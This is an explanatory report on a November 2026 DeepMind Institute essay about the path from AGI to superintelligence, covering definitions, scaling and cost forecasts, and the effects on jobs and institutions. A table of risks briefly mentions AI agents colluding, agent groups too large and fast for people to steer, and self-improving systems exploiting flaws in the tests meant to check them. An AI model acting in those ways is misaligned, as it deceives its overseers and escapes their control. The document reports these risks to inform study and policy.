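# Risks of the move from AGI to superintelligence in Tim Genewein's November 2026 DeepMind essay

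## The essay, its author and its definitions of AGI and superintelligence

*What comes after AGI?*, an essay by Tim Genewein, a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, discusses how AI might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial general superintelligence (ASI), and the risks of that development. The DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's platform for essays on advanced AI, published it on 19 November 2026. AGI is roughly an AI system as capable as an ordinary person across most mental work, while ASI is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

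Genewein describes the study of the period beyond AGI as moving "from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance questions". In *Google Deepmind*, an account of the essay for the Greek technology site Techmaniacs, Koumpouras (2026) writes that Genewein considers the move to ASI a realistic prospect that scientists and institutions need to prepare for now.

### The DeepMind Institute and the June report

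The DeepMind Institute was two months old when Genewein's essay came out. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, names three directors: Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist; Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chair; and James Manyika, a Google president whose responsibilities include research. Legg is also managing editor. In their launch essay, the directors named cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns and "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a later one. The Institute states in a disclaimer on everything it publishes that the pieces contain their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". Genewein's essay is therefore one employee's thinking, published on a platform that senior colleagues run.

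The Institute's editors filed the essay under "AI development" rather than "Safety", two of the Institute's six subject categories. The choice fits the contents, since six of the essay's eight headings concern the technical routes to ASI. It is weak evidence about how seriously Genewein takes the risks, because a category mostly helps readers find things.

The essay follows a much longer report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the same four routes over some sixty pages. Genewein is the essay's only author and one of the report's fourteen, all of whom were at Google DeepMind when they did the work. They released the report in June 2026 and a third version on 11 November, eight days before the essay. The two are easy to confuse, and a claim in one does not necessarily appear in the other.

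Legg, the Institute's managing editor, is the last author of the June report. He and Marcus Hutter, another of its authors, devised the measure of intelligence that the report's definitions draw on. The report covers only technological progress and several times places the consequences for society outside its scope. It is the fuller source on how ASI might come about, but it was not meant to cover the dangers in full.

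### What counts as AGI

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They take this standard from a five-level scale by Morris and colleagues, who call it "Competent AGI". Matching the median person today is easier than matching an expert, and a system can do worse than that on some tasks and still qualify. Because current models already beat people at many tasks and fall short mainly in breadth, the authors expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start.

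The essay's own wording seems close to this. According to Koumpouras, Genewein uses "AGI" to mean systems that equal human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks. "Nearly all" is a little stricter than "most", and this definition doesn't mention the median.

The Institute's directors define AGI even more strictly, and Legg's name is on both definitions. According to Constantin, they reserve the term in their launch essay for a system with every mental ability that a human brain has. A machine could match the median person on most tasks and still not meet this definition because of one persistent weakness.

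In the autumn of 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. OpenAI had just released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. Test scores do not settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

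Genewein and colleagues side with Legg. They describe a fairly broad consensus that the current approach to building models is insufficient for AGI, and say researchers are trying to add learning that continues after training, much longer working memory, and reliable decision-making in interactive settings. The essay starts from AGI, so someone who thinks the median standard has already been met will read it as a description of the present, while on the directors' standard AGI has not yet arrived.

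Researchers also disagree about whether AGI has to be a single system. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an earlier essay for the Institute, suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. In the June report, an AGI is about as intelligent as one human being, and a society of agents is one of the ways to get from AGI to ASI.

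### The bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

A single ASI might consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, which makes it hard to say whether it is one mind or many. The authors avoid this question by defining ASI relative to human organizations. An ASI must outperform the best that a large, well-coordinated group of human experts could achieve, whether through its most gifted member or a team of the ideal size.

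The human standard keeps moving because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, the essay compares an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would surpass the result of 200,000 person-years of work in perhaps a year or less. The essay compares the size of such a group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation.

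The June report offers these figures to give the idea "a bit more flavor" and does not hold to them strictly. Its closing summary mentions only thousands of experts working for years. The figures do not necessarily apply to Genewein's essay or to looser descriptions of superintelligence. Koumpouras, for example, explains ASI to Greek readers as machine intelligence far beyond the most capable humans. This description is his, not Genewein's, but it is a common one and sets a lower bar. A machine somewhat like a tireless genius would meet it and could still achieve less than a research field of 20,000 people. Any danger that requires only a machine better than the best individual would therefore arrive before ASI in the June report's sense, perhaps well before.

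The authors also considered a stricter definition, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. They rejected it partly because the bar might be much higher and partly because it invites the conclusion that people would be obsolete. They argue that even if humans could contribute no further thinking, it would still take humans to put the system to uses that humans find worthwhile.

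### A continuum with a theoretical top

The first section of the essay has the heading "The continuum of general intelligence", and the June report supplies the theory behind the phrase. It comes from a measure that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π (any system that observes and acts) is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ stands for an environment together with a task, and the sum runs over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment that needs ten more bits of description than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. Under this definition, intelligence is average performance over all possible tasks, with simpler tasks weighted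 more heavily.

The formula has no special point at the human level. A median person would have some score, a research institute would have a higher one, and still higher scores are possible. Genewein and colleagues therefore define AGI and ASI loosely, since they need only a large gap between the two, not exact thresholds.

The top of the scale is what they call Universal AI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. Hutter's mathematical model of it is AIXI. AIXI treats every computable world as a possible environment and initially assigns higher probabilities to simpler worlds. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward under them. No agent does better on average across all these worlds, weighted by their initial probabilities, though some may do better in a particular world.

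Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Programs can only approximate it from below, and crude approximations need steeply more computing power for each small improvement. The score is incomputable for the same reason. The continuum therefore ranks possible minds, but no one can measure how far a real system is from AGI or ASI. The authors say that they do not use the score literally. They also concede that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to care about in the one world we have, and that real systems can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one.

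The authors use the practical advantages of software to argue that machines will move up the scale of intelligence, since a smooth scale does not by itself show that they will. Developers can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned. They can pause it, speed it up or move it to a better computer, and thousands of copies can pool what they learn. Each of these advantages grows with computing power, and human brains have no equivalent. The authors conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones. This seems to me the stronger half of the case, since it relies on properties that software already has.

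### Why a superintelligence would not be all-powerful

Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some limits come from physics. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and any computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase information. Other limits come from logic and mathematics. There are questions no program can answer, and some problems may take impossibly long to solve exactly.

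The most familiar limits are time and incomplete knowledge. Physical processes take time, so a system that cannot simulate an organism precisely enough has to wait five years to find out how a drug affects it over five years. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Weather, economies and societies are hard to predict because measurements are never complete or perfectly precise, and a system that cannot predict something will struggle to control it.

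By the authors' own account, these limits offer little reassurance. They say we cannot tell from the limits whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They give the example of chess, where provably perfect play would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, so not even an ASI will achieve it. But very strong play doesn't require that search, because good approximations take far less computation. Proving that a perfect solution is out of reach therefore doesn't establish how good an imperfect one can be.

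Some supposed limits are also only conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science about how slowly any program must solve a certain basic logic problem. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it by AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic among the recent achievements of frontier models. The need to wait for real experiments seems a firmer limit, though it affects how fast an ASI could act more than what it could eventually do.

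### Four pathways, and where the risks come up

The essay and the June report describe the same four routes from AGI to ASI, under slightly different names. In the essay's order they are:

- Scaling models and data: developers go on enlarging models, training data and computing power, as they have for the past decade.
- Technological paradigm shifts: researchers find a way of building AI that departs sharply from today's large pretrained networks.
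- Improving agent coordination: many AI agents work together, under central direction or through something like a market, and achieve what none of them could alone.
- Recursive self-improvement (RSI): AI does the work that improves the next generation of AI, which can then do that work better.

Koumpouras presents four developments of this kind as requirements for the leap to superintelligence, which is probably too strong. In the June report, the routes run in parallel, none blocks another, and progress on one may speed up the rest. The essay's last heading, "The many roads to ASI", also suggests several possible routes. Scaling is the only route with a historical record from which to forecast.

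The Institute describes the essay as covering "technical pathways, economic scale, and risks". The first two have their own headings, including one for "cognitive industrialization", Genewein's term for mental work becoming a cheap, standardized commodity. No heading mentions risk. Most of the dangers in the June report also appear within discussions of a route or an obstacle. The essay's headings closely follow the June report's subjects, so the table lists each heading beside the risks that Genewein and colleagues raise on that subject.

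| Heading in the essay | Risks that Genewein and colleagues raise on the same subject |
|---|---|
| The continuum of general intelligence | Failure to recognize an ASI, for want of tests that work above the human level |
| Cognitive industrialization | Upheaval in job markets, the economy, education and politics |
| Scaling models and data | Growing demand for energy, land, water and rare earths |
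| Technological paradigm shifts | Changes that forecasters cannot anticipate |
| Improving agent coordination | Falsehoods that spread from agent to agent, collusion, and groups too large and fast for people to steer |
| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Explosive acceleration, and systems that exploit flaws in the tests meant to check them |
| Four pathways from AGI to ASI; The many roads to ASI | Gains that compound across routes, and competition that overrides attempts to slow down |

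## How the essay estimates the economic scale of the transition

Genewein and colleagues forecast how much machine thinking the world could afford by multiplying three yearly growth rates. 凤凰网's *AI成本或暴降百万倍* (2026), a short account on a Chinese news portal, reports the same three rates. Small changes in these rates make a very large difference to the forecast after ten years.

### Tenfold growth a year

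The amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys has grown by about 1.5× a year for six decades. Genewein and colleagues think this is perhaps the least uncertain of their three figures, and it has by far the longest record.

Companies' investment in hardware has also grown by roughly 2.5× a year for the past decade. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.75× a year, which is close to the separately measured growth of about 4× a year in the computation used for developers' largest training runs over the same period. But the investment rate is the hardest of the three to sustain. After ten more years at 2.5×, companies would be spending about 9,500 times as much as they do now. Even if they spent only $100 billion a year today, that would come to more than $900 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

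The last rate is for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. The essay estimates that this improves 3× a year. Its longest record starts with AlexNet, a network that set a standard for recognizing objects in photographs in 2012. The computation needed to train a network that does equally well has since fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. Studies of language models have found similar or faster gains, though over fewer years. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 6× a year.

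A program that needs a third of the computation lets the same data center do three times the work, as if the owner had bought two more data centers. This is why the authors count better algorithms as extra hardware and multiply all three rates into a single measure, effective compute:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The essay rounds this down to 10× a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion over ten years. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

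The essay says that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller because errors in the three factors compound. Without rounding the yearly rate to 10×, the ten-year total would be about 32 billion. If each of the three rates were 20% lower, effective compute would grow by 5.76× a year and the total would be about 40 million. With Ho and colleagues' 6× for efficiency, the yearly rate would be 22.5×. The essay places its 10× at the lower end of published estimates, and the 10 billion is best read as a rough indication of scale.

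### From $1 billion to $1,000

Genewein and colleagues leave investment out when estimating the cost of a single task. Spending more money buys more machines, but it doesn't make any one task cheaper. Multiplying the yearly gains from hardware (1.5×) and algorithms (3×) gives 4.5×, which they state as a fall of at least 4× a year in the cost of running a fixed AI workload.

The 3× above comes from AlexNet's record and is about training. The cost of a task depends on inference, which means running a trained model, so this calculation uses a different 3×, from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). That figure is based on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can offer the same open-weight model, so its price is probably closer to what the computation costs. The essay acknowledges that nobody has yet observed these gains for a whole decade,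 so the cost forecast extends a fairly short record a long way.

If costs fall by a factor of four each year, a computing workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. 凤凰网 reports the essay's example as a fall from $1 billion to $1,000. The table shows how the result depends on the yearly rate and how long the trend lasts.

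| Yearly fall in cost | A $1 billion workload after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (hardware gains only) | $132 million | $17 million |
| 2× | $31 million | $1 million |
| 3× | $4.1 million | $17,000 |
| 4× (the authors' figure) | $1 million | $950 |
| 4.5× (the same without rounding) | $540,000 | $290 |

If the trend stops after five years, the workload costs about $1 million, the same as after ten years at 2×. A mid-sized company could pay that, but few private individuals could. The cost would still have fallen a thousandfold, so a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $1. How much the forecast matters in practice therefore depends a good deal on the task's current cost. For the most expensive work, whether the trend lasts five years or ten determines who can afford it.

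### How many agents there could be

Genewein also forecasts the number of AI agents, though more cautiously. According to 凤凰网, he expects that if current trends continue, the effective number of agents at today's level could grow more than 1,000-fold by 2030 and more than a billion-fold within ten years. "Effective" presumably accounts for speed, since an agent that runs ten times as fast does the work of ten.

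At 10× a year from November 2026, effective compute would grow a little over 1,000-fold by the start of 2030 and more than 10,000-fold by the end of that year. Over ten years it would grow 10 billion-fold, so the essay's longer forecast is a tenth of what extrapolation gives. This is probably because some of the new computing power will go to uses other than running agents, such as training new models. If nine tenths of it did, 10 billion would become one billion. Alternatively, "more than a billion" may be a safe minimum.

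But even a billion is a lot to expect. With no growth in spending, 4.5× a year for ten years gives about 3.4 million times as many agents. To reach a billion, companies would have to raise spending nearly 300-fold, which would take a little over six years at the 2.5× rate. Alternatively, algorithmic efficiency could improve by 5.3× a year instead of 3×, a rate within the range researchers have measured for training. The forecast could come true either way, but it needs more than the well-established trends, so it isn't conservative in that sense.

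Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, that the number of AI systems could grow by about 25× a year. At that rate, the number would grow a billion-fold in between six and seven years.

### Why measured prices fall faster than 4× a year

The research group Epoch AI reported in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price customers pay per token (the small unit of text by which providers charge) fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 for the same level of performance. The size of the fall varied across tasks.

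A newer study by Epoch AI uses a better measure, the cost of reaching a given score on a test, which accounts for both the price of tokens and the number a model needs. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Epoch AI took five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach each score with the models on sale at different dates over the past three years. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. It fell 16× to 19× a year for mathematics and 7× to 10× for game-based puzzles. Coarser evidence suggests that the overall rate goes back to late 2021, when OpenAI fully released its GPT-3 model.

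In one example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller but still very fast decline in prices, of 5× to 10× a year, on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They combined price data from Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis.

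Both results are well above 4× a year. Genewein and colleagues explain the gap by price competition and by improvements in how companies serve their models to customers, on top of the gains in hardware and algorithms. Competition lowers the price without lowering the cost, because the first company whose model reaches some level can charge extra for it only until rivals catch up. Better serving also reduces what the company spends on each answer. Handling many customers' requests at once, for example, keeps chips busier, so each answer uses less hardware time. Because part of the gap comes from such savings, the true cost may be falling somewhat faster than 4× a year.

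A price can even be lower than the cost. Nils Lehr, an early commenter on the summary by Roodman and Bye, pointed out that AI companies have been running at a loss with investors' money, so customers may be getting a subsidy. He expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses added back in.

The most useful result for judging the $1 billion example is that the price decline slows over time. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75× a year when that level is new, but at 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this may be because competition quickly removes the early premium. The $1 billion example follows one fixed workload for ten years, so the later rate is the relevant one for most of that time. That rate is very close to the 4.5× that Genewein and his co-authors get from hardware and algorithms. Extending the 13× average for ten years would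 bring a $1 billion workload down to less than one cent, which is not believable. The 4× looks sensible, although the decline may keep slowing after the second year.

Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. A customer who wants finished work pays for failed attempts, for checking the result and often for a person to approve it. Another commenter, who goes by Mira, expected this total to fall much more slowly than the price of an answer. That seems right as long as people do the checking, because their wages don't fall by 4× a year. If the computation for a job costs $900 and a person's review costs $100, even free computation would make the job only ten times cheaper.

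### Cognitive industrialization

Genewein and colleagues expect these falling costs to change mental work the way machines changed manual work. When many suppliers can do the same cognitive task cheaply, the task becomes standardized and customers can easily switch suppliers. Companies then build large-scale infrastructure to automate it. Genewein and colleagues call this process cognitive industrialization.

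The argument holds even if the best models never improve again. If hardware and algorithms kept getting cheaper, almost everyone would be able to do work that only a few well-funded laboratories can do today. The essay's examples include proving a result about the equations of fluid flow (a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem), translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafting fixes for them. The essay describes a hypothetical world in which anyone could launch runs like these for a few dollars. If costs fell 4× a year for ten years, any run that costs a few million dollars today would fall to that price.

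The essay calls some degree of cognitive industrialization highly plausible, even if its estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years. This is the best-supported part of the forecast. A thousandfold fall in cost would make a great deal of routine mental work nearly free, and the table shows that costs would fall that far after five years at 4× or ten years at 2×. The forecast is much less informative about the quality of that work. Tasks that the models can't do would still need people, and the essay predicts that these tasks will become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them as well.

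### What could use up the gains

The authors raise objections to their own forecast. More advanced models might need much more computing power, and a large share of useful work might require those models. Older abilities would then become cheap while the work people most want done stayed expensive. There is some recent evidence for this. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more costly models, so the best performance available can become more expensive even as the price of last year's performance falls quickly.

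Genewein and colleagues make an exception to their argument for adversarial situations, in which people may need the strongest models. A company can translate its manuals with an old, cheap model and lose nothing, but the low price doesn't help much if the company uses that model to defend its network against attackers with a newer one.

Their second objection, which also concerns conflict, is that cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity a reason to use far more of it. Suppose the cost of searching a program for flaws falls a thousandfold in five years, and attackers respond by searching a thousand times as much. Defenders must do the same to keep up, so they spend as much on security as before, even though the cost of each search has fallen exactly as forecast.

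The third possibility is that AI research takes much of the new computing power, or that developers use it for large simulations that generate training data. Either would leave fewer agents for other work. If research took a fixed share, however, the effect would be modest. Even a 90% share would reduce the number of agents only by a factor of ten, which one year of growth at the essay's rate would offset.

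Models that keep getting larger would lower the forecast much more, because their effect compounds. If the computing power a useful agent needs grew by 3× a year, the number of agents would grow by 3.3× a year instead of 10×. Over ten years, the number would increase about 170,000-fold, far short of a billion.

The essay concedes that, for all these reasons, costs may fall more slowly than it estimates, but it still considers it highly plausible that at least today's AI abilities will become a commodity to a fair degree. The objections barely weaken this modest claim, since they mostly concern newer models and competitive uses. They matter more if someone reads the billion-fold figure as a forecast of how much work AI will do at the frontier.

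### Whether speed and numbers are enough for superintelligence

Increasing effective compute ten billion times doesn't necessarily make AI ten billion times as intelligent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten years, capabilities could rise in ten equal steps, one for each tenfold increase, or grow exponentially, in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome or anything in between is possible, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could make growth even faster.

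Giving one system more computing power has limited benefits. Current models do better with more computation per question, but the gains level off fairly soon. On some problems, progress comes from better search methods because trying every solution quickly becomes impractical. If each added element doubles the number of possible solutions, an exhaustive search with ten billion times the computing power can handle only about 33 more elements.

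Extra computing power can also run more copies of an AGI, and run them faster. The essay describes millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware allows. It says it is hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a person. The essay's bar for ASI involves about 200,000 person-years of expert work, and 2,000 AGIs running at a hundred times human speed would put in that many person-years in one year.

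But those years of work could be at the level of a median person, while the relevant standard is expert performance. Assigning more people of ordinary ability to a hard mathematics problem does not reliably solve it. The first AGIs would probably be better than a median person on many tasks. The authors also describe an intermediate system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks but does not surpass them. They would arguably call this a form of superintelligence, although it falls short of their definition of ASI.

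The essay is later more careful about what large groups of agents can do. Adding agents helps directly with problems that divide into parts they can work on at once, such as testing thousands of candidate designs in simulation. When each step depends on the one before, only speed helps. The essay leaves open whether groups of agents could handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks. The answer determines whether such groups would count as an ASI, which has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. Speed and numbers alone could plausibly produce a system that outperforms those experts on work that divides well. This would be a weaker kind of superintelligence than the essay defines, but it could arrive without any further improvement in the individual AGI.

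## Disruption of work, the economy and institutions

AI could disrupt work without reaching superintelligence, and even without models improving. Falling costs alone would be enough to bring about the cognitive industrialization that Genewein and colleagues describe.

The essay makes few firm claims about who would lose and how quickly. The effect on jobs, according to the essay, depends on further assumptions, and it is unclear what a labor force would look like if AI services undercut people on many cognitive tasks. The essay mentions that capital could replace labor as the main economic resource, with possible effects on the social contract, but leaves the analysis to others. It suggests, in similarly broad terms, more research, timely policymaking and perhaps a deliberate limit on the pace of AI progress, which would give society longer to adapt.

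*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030 in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. On the mildest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median American adult in the paper's survey expected something in between, with GDP rising by 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falling by 4%. The range is wide because the paths start from different assumptions about AI, and the model can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

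On the extreme path, labor's share of income also falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group would still earn the same total as before if the economy grew by a third, which takes about two years at 15% a year. But the people who had lost their jobs would receive little of that income.

### Why automating part of a job adds pressure on the rest

Genewein and colleagues don't explain why pressure would rise to automate the remaining bottlenecks, the tasks that still need people.

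Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours, and an AI system takes over eight of them at almost no cost. The remaining two hours are now nearly the whole cost of the contract. A tool that saves one of those two hours would now make the contract 50% cheaper, compared with 10% before, and a law firm that had the tool could undercut every competitor that didn't. Each round of automation therefore makes the next one more valuable, as long as somebody can build the tool.

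Whether lawyers lose their jobs in the meantime depends on demand. The same lawyers can now produce five times as many contracts. If clients want that many at the lower price, nobody has to leave, but if they want only twice as many as before, 60% of the lawyers' hours are no longer needed. The lawyers who remain may do well for a while because the whole business depends on their work, but their employers will focus most on replacing them for the same reason.

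### One break or a series of changes

If AI progress keeps accelerating, Genewein and colleagues expect "a series of transformative societal changes" as breakthroughs follow one another across science and technology. They think the common picture of a single upheaval when AGI arrives could be wrong. Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist who regards AI as a more ordinary technology, rejects that picture in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* He sees no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

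Falling costs could produce such a series even without breakthroughs. If the cost of AI fell fourfold each year, the rate in the June report, work for which AI costs four times as much as a person today would shift to AI in about a year, and work for which it costs 64 times as much would follow two years later. Someone who started a three-year course now, for an occupation in which AI costs 50 times as much as a person, would graduate just after AI had become cheaper. This applies only to work that AI can already do at some price.

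A series of changes lets governments learn from the early rounds, which a single break would not, but it is much harder on individuals. Suppose a displaced worker gives up two years' pay to retrain for a job that pays 25% more than one she could take immediately. She has to keep the new job for eight years to recover the lost pay. If a new wave of automation comes every five years, she is better off not retraining, and an employer has the same reason not to train her.

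The speed at which waves of job losses arrive matters as much as their total size. If 2% of workers lose their jobs each year and take six months to find another, about 1% are out of work at any time. If 10% lose their jobs each year and take a year to find another, about 10% are out of work. People are likely to search longer when displacement is fast, because more of them are competing for the same openings and fewer occupations look safe.

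### Coordination as well as skill

Genewein and colleagues base their picture of the economy mainly on how many copies of an AI system people could run, and how cheaply. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an earlier essay for the DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation also depends on how well AI agents work together. Legg is also an author of the June report by Genewein and colleagues.

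The three set out their model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). It separates competence, meaning skill at particular tasks, from coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. In their worked example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence and c its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly, then levels off. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 members. This best size is 6 when c is 0.75, 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99, and it has no limit when c is 1 or more. It doesn't depend on competence, so more skilled AI makes a firm more productive but gives it no reason to grow. AI that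 coordinates better than the threshold of 1, which Imas and colleagues call supercooperative, could let one giant firm take over a large market.

Their example also shows how people can stay competitive with machines that are more capable than any one person. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in each, which a low score in either skill pulls down sharply. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has 5. An AI system that scored 4 for both skills would be more than twice as competent as any single worker but still less competent than the team. Adding copies of it wouldn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

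The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at both coding and writing, but they make everyone around them more productive. A wage of 1 equals the cost of running one AI copy, and anyone can get 0.25 by not working.

| AI in the economy | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | Earn about 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
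| Better than everyone at tasks, no better at coordination | Earn 0.39 | Earn 0.48 |
| Past the coordination threshold, not better than the best people at tasks | All keep their jobs | Some lose their jobs |
| Just past both thresholds | Keep jobs in a small market | Lose their jobs |

With AI at the level of the average person, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but their pay falls by 30% to 46% because AI firms lower the price of what these people make. In a post about the work, Imas likewise expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment.

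People at a bottleneck do not necessarily prosper, as the coordinators' pay shows. Once AI surpasses everyone at the tasks themselves, coordination is the scarce skill and coordinators earn more than specialists, but they earn a fifth of what they did before AI. In another of the paper's examples, larger firms raise coordinators' pay for a time, until further AI progress lowers it.

Imas and colleagues also find that displacement can be gradual or abrupt. They show this by raising what people can get outside work to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. If people and AI work in the same firm, the firm replaces its specialists gradually as AI slowly gets better at the tasks. If they work in separate firms, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well below the threshold of 1. Then all twelve lose their jobs at once, because AI firms have become cheaper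 than human ones. A single economy could go through both stages, with unemployment rising slowly and then jumping. A government that had based its plans on the slow rise would be badly prepared for the jump.

The billions of cheap copies in Genewein's picture would not necessarily reorganize the economy, because copies that coordinate poorly work best in small groups. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the workflow. Those results are old for this field, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI estimated that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs.

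The qualification is less reassuring about jobs, however, because the example holds the cost of an AI copy fixed, while Genewein and colleagues expect it to fall fourfold a year. In the model's simplest case of separate firms, human firms survive as long as they produce more per dollar than AI firms, counting workers at the lowest wage they would accept. If human firms produced 16 times as much per dollar today, they would lose that advantage in two years at the June report's rate, even if AI's skills and coordination did not improve. Cheap copies could therefore displace people even if they never formed giant firms. Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and call the example's output formula a little "ad hoc", so the order of events deserves more attention than the numbers.

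### The labor market so far

Imas describes the wider economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" so far, despite exponential growth in what AI agents can do. Imas and colleagues see no big effects on employment or market structure, but they mention leaner startups, flatter management structures, and steady or growing demand for experienced managers of complex projects.

They attribute this to current AI being skilled at many tasks but still fairly poor at coordinating. The pattern would also fit an economy where companies had been slow to adopt AI, so it is weak support for their model in particular.

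If pay falls before jobs disappear, as the model predicts, workers could be affected even while employment holds steady, so wage data would be a better early test than employment data.

We can't infer much from this about the June report's forecast, which concerns what happens after costs have fallen a thousandfold or more. Hiring is also worth watching in the meantime, because a fall in hiring involves no layoffs and can go unnoticed for years. If firms stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of the experienced people who do the work AI can't.

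### Pressure on institutions

Institutions face a similar bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues ask how science would reach agreement on what is known if automated research produced an overwhelming volume of results. They mention that OpenAI has already generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians still have to decide which correct proofs are worth reading, and their numbers wouldn't keep up if the volume of proofs grew tenfold a year.

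Other institutions also rely, unintentionally, on the effort that writing takes. A planning office can consider every objection partly because few residents bother to write one. If AI can write a detailed objection for a few cents, the office will need either many more staff or its own AI systems to read them all, and the AI systems will be much cheaper. Institutions could therefore hand over judgments to AI because of the volume, without anyone having decided that it was good enough to make them.

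### What governments could do

For the effects on jobs, Genewein and colleagues refer readers to *Economic Policy for AGI* by the Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), which evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption. It assesses whether each policy would protect people's agency and democratic power, whether it would support their welfare and resilience, how well it would hold up across different scenarios, and how feasible it is. The first criterion is unusual for an economic policy because it accounts for the risk that people could have enough money and still lose influence when nobody needs their work.

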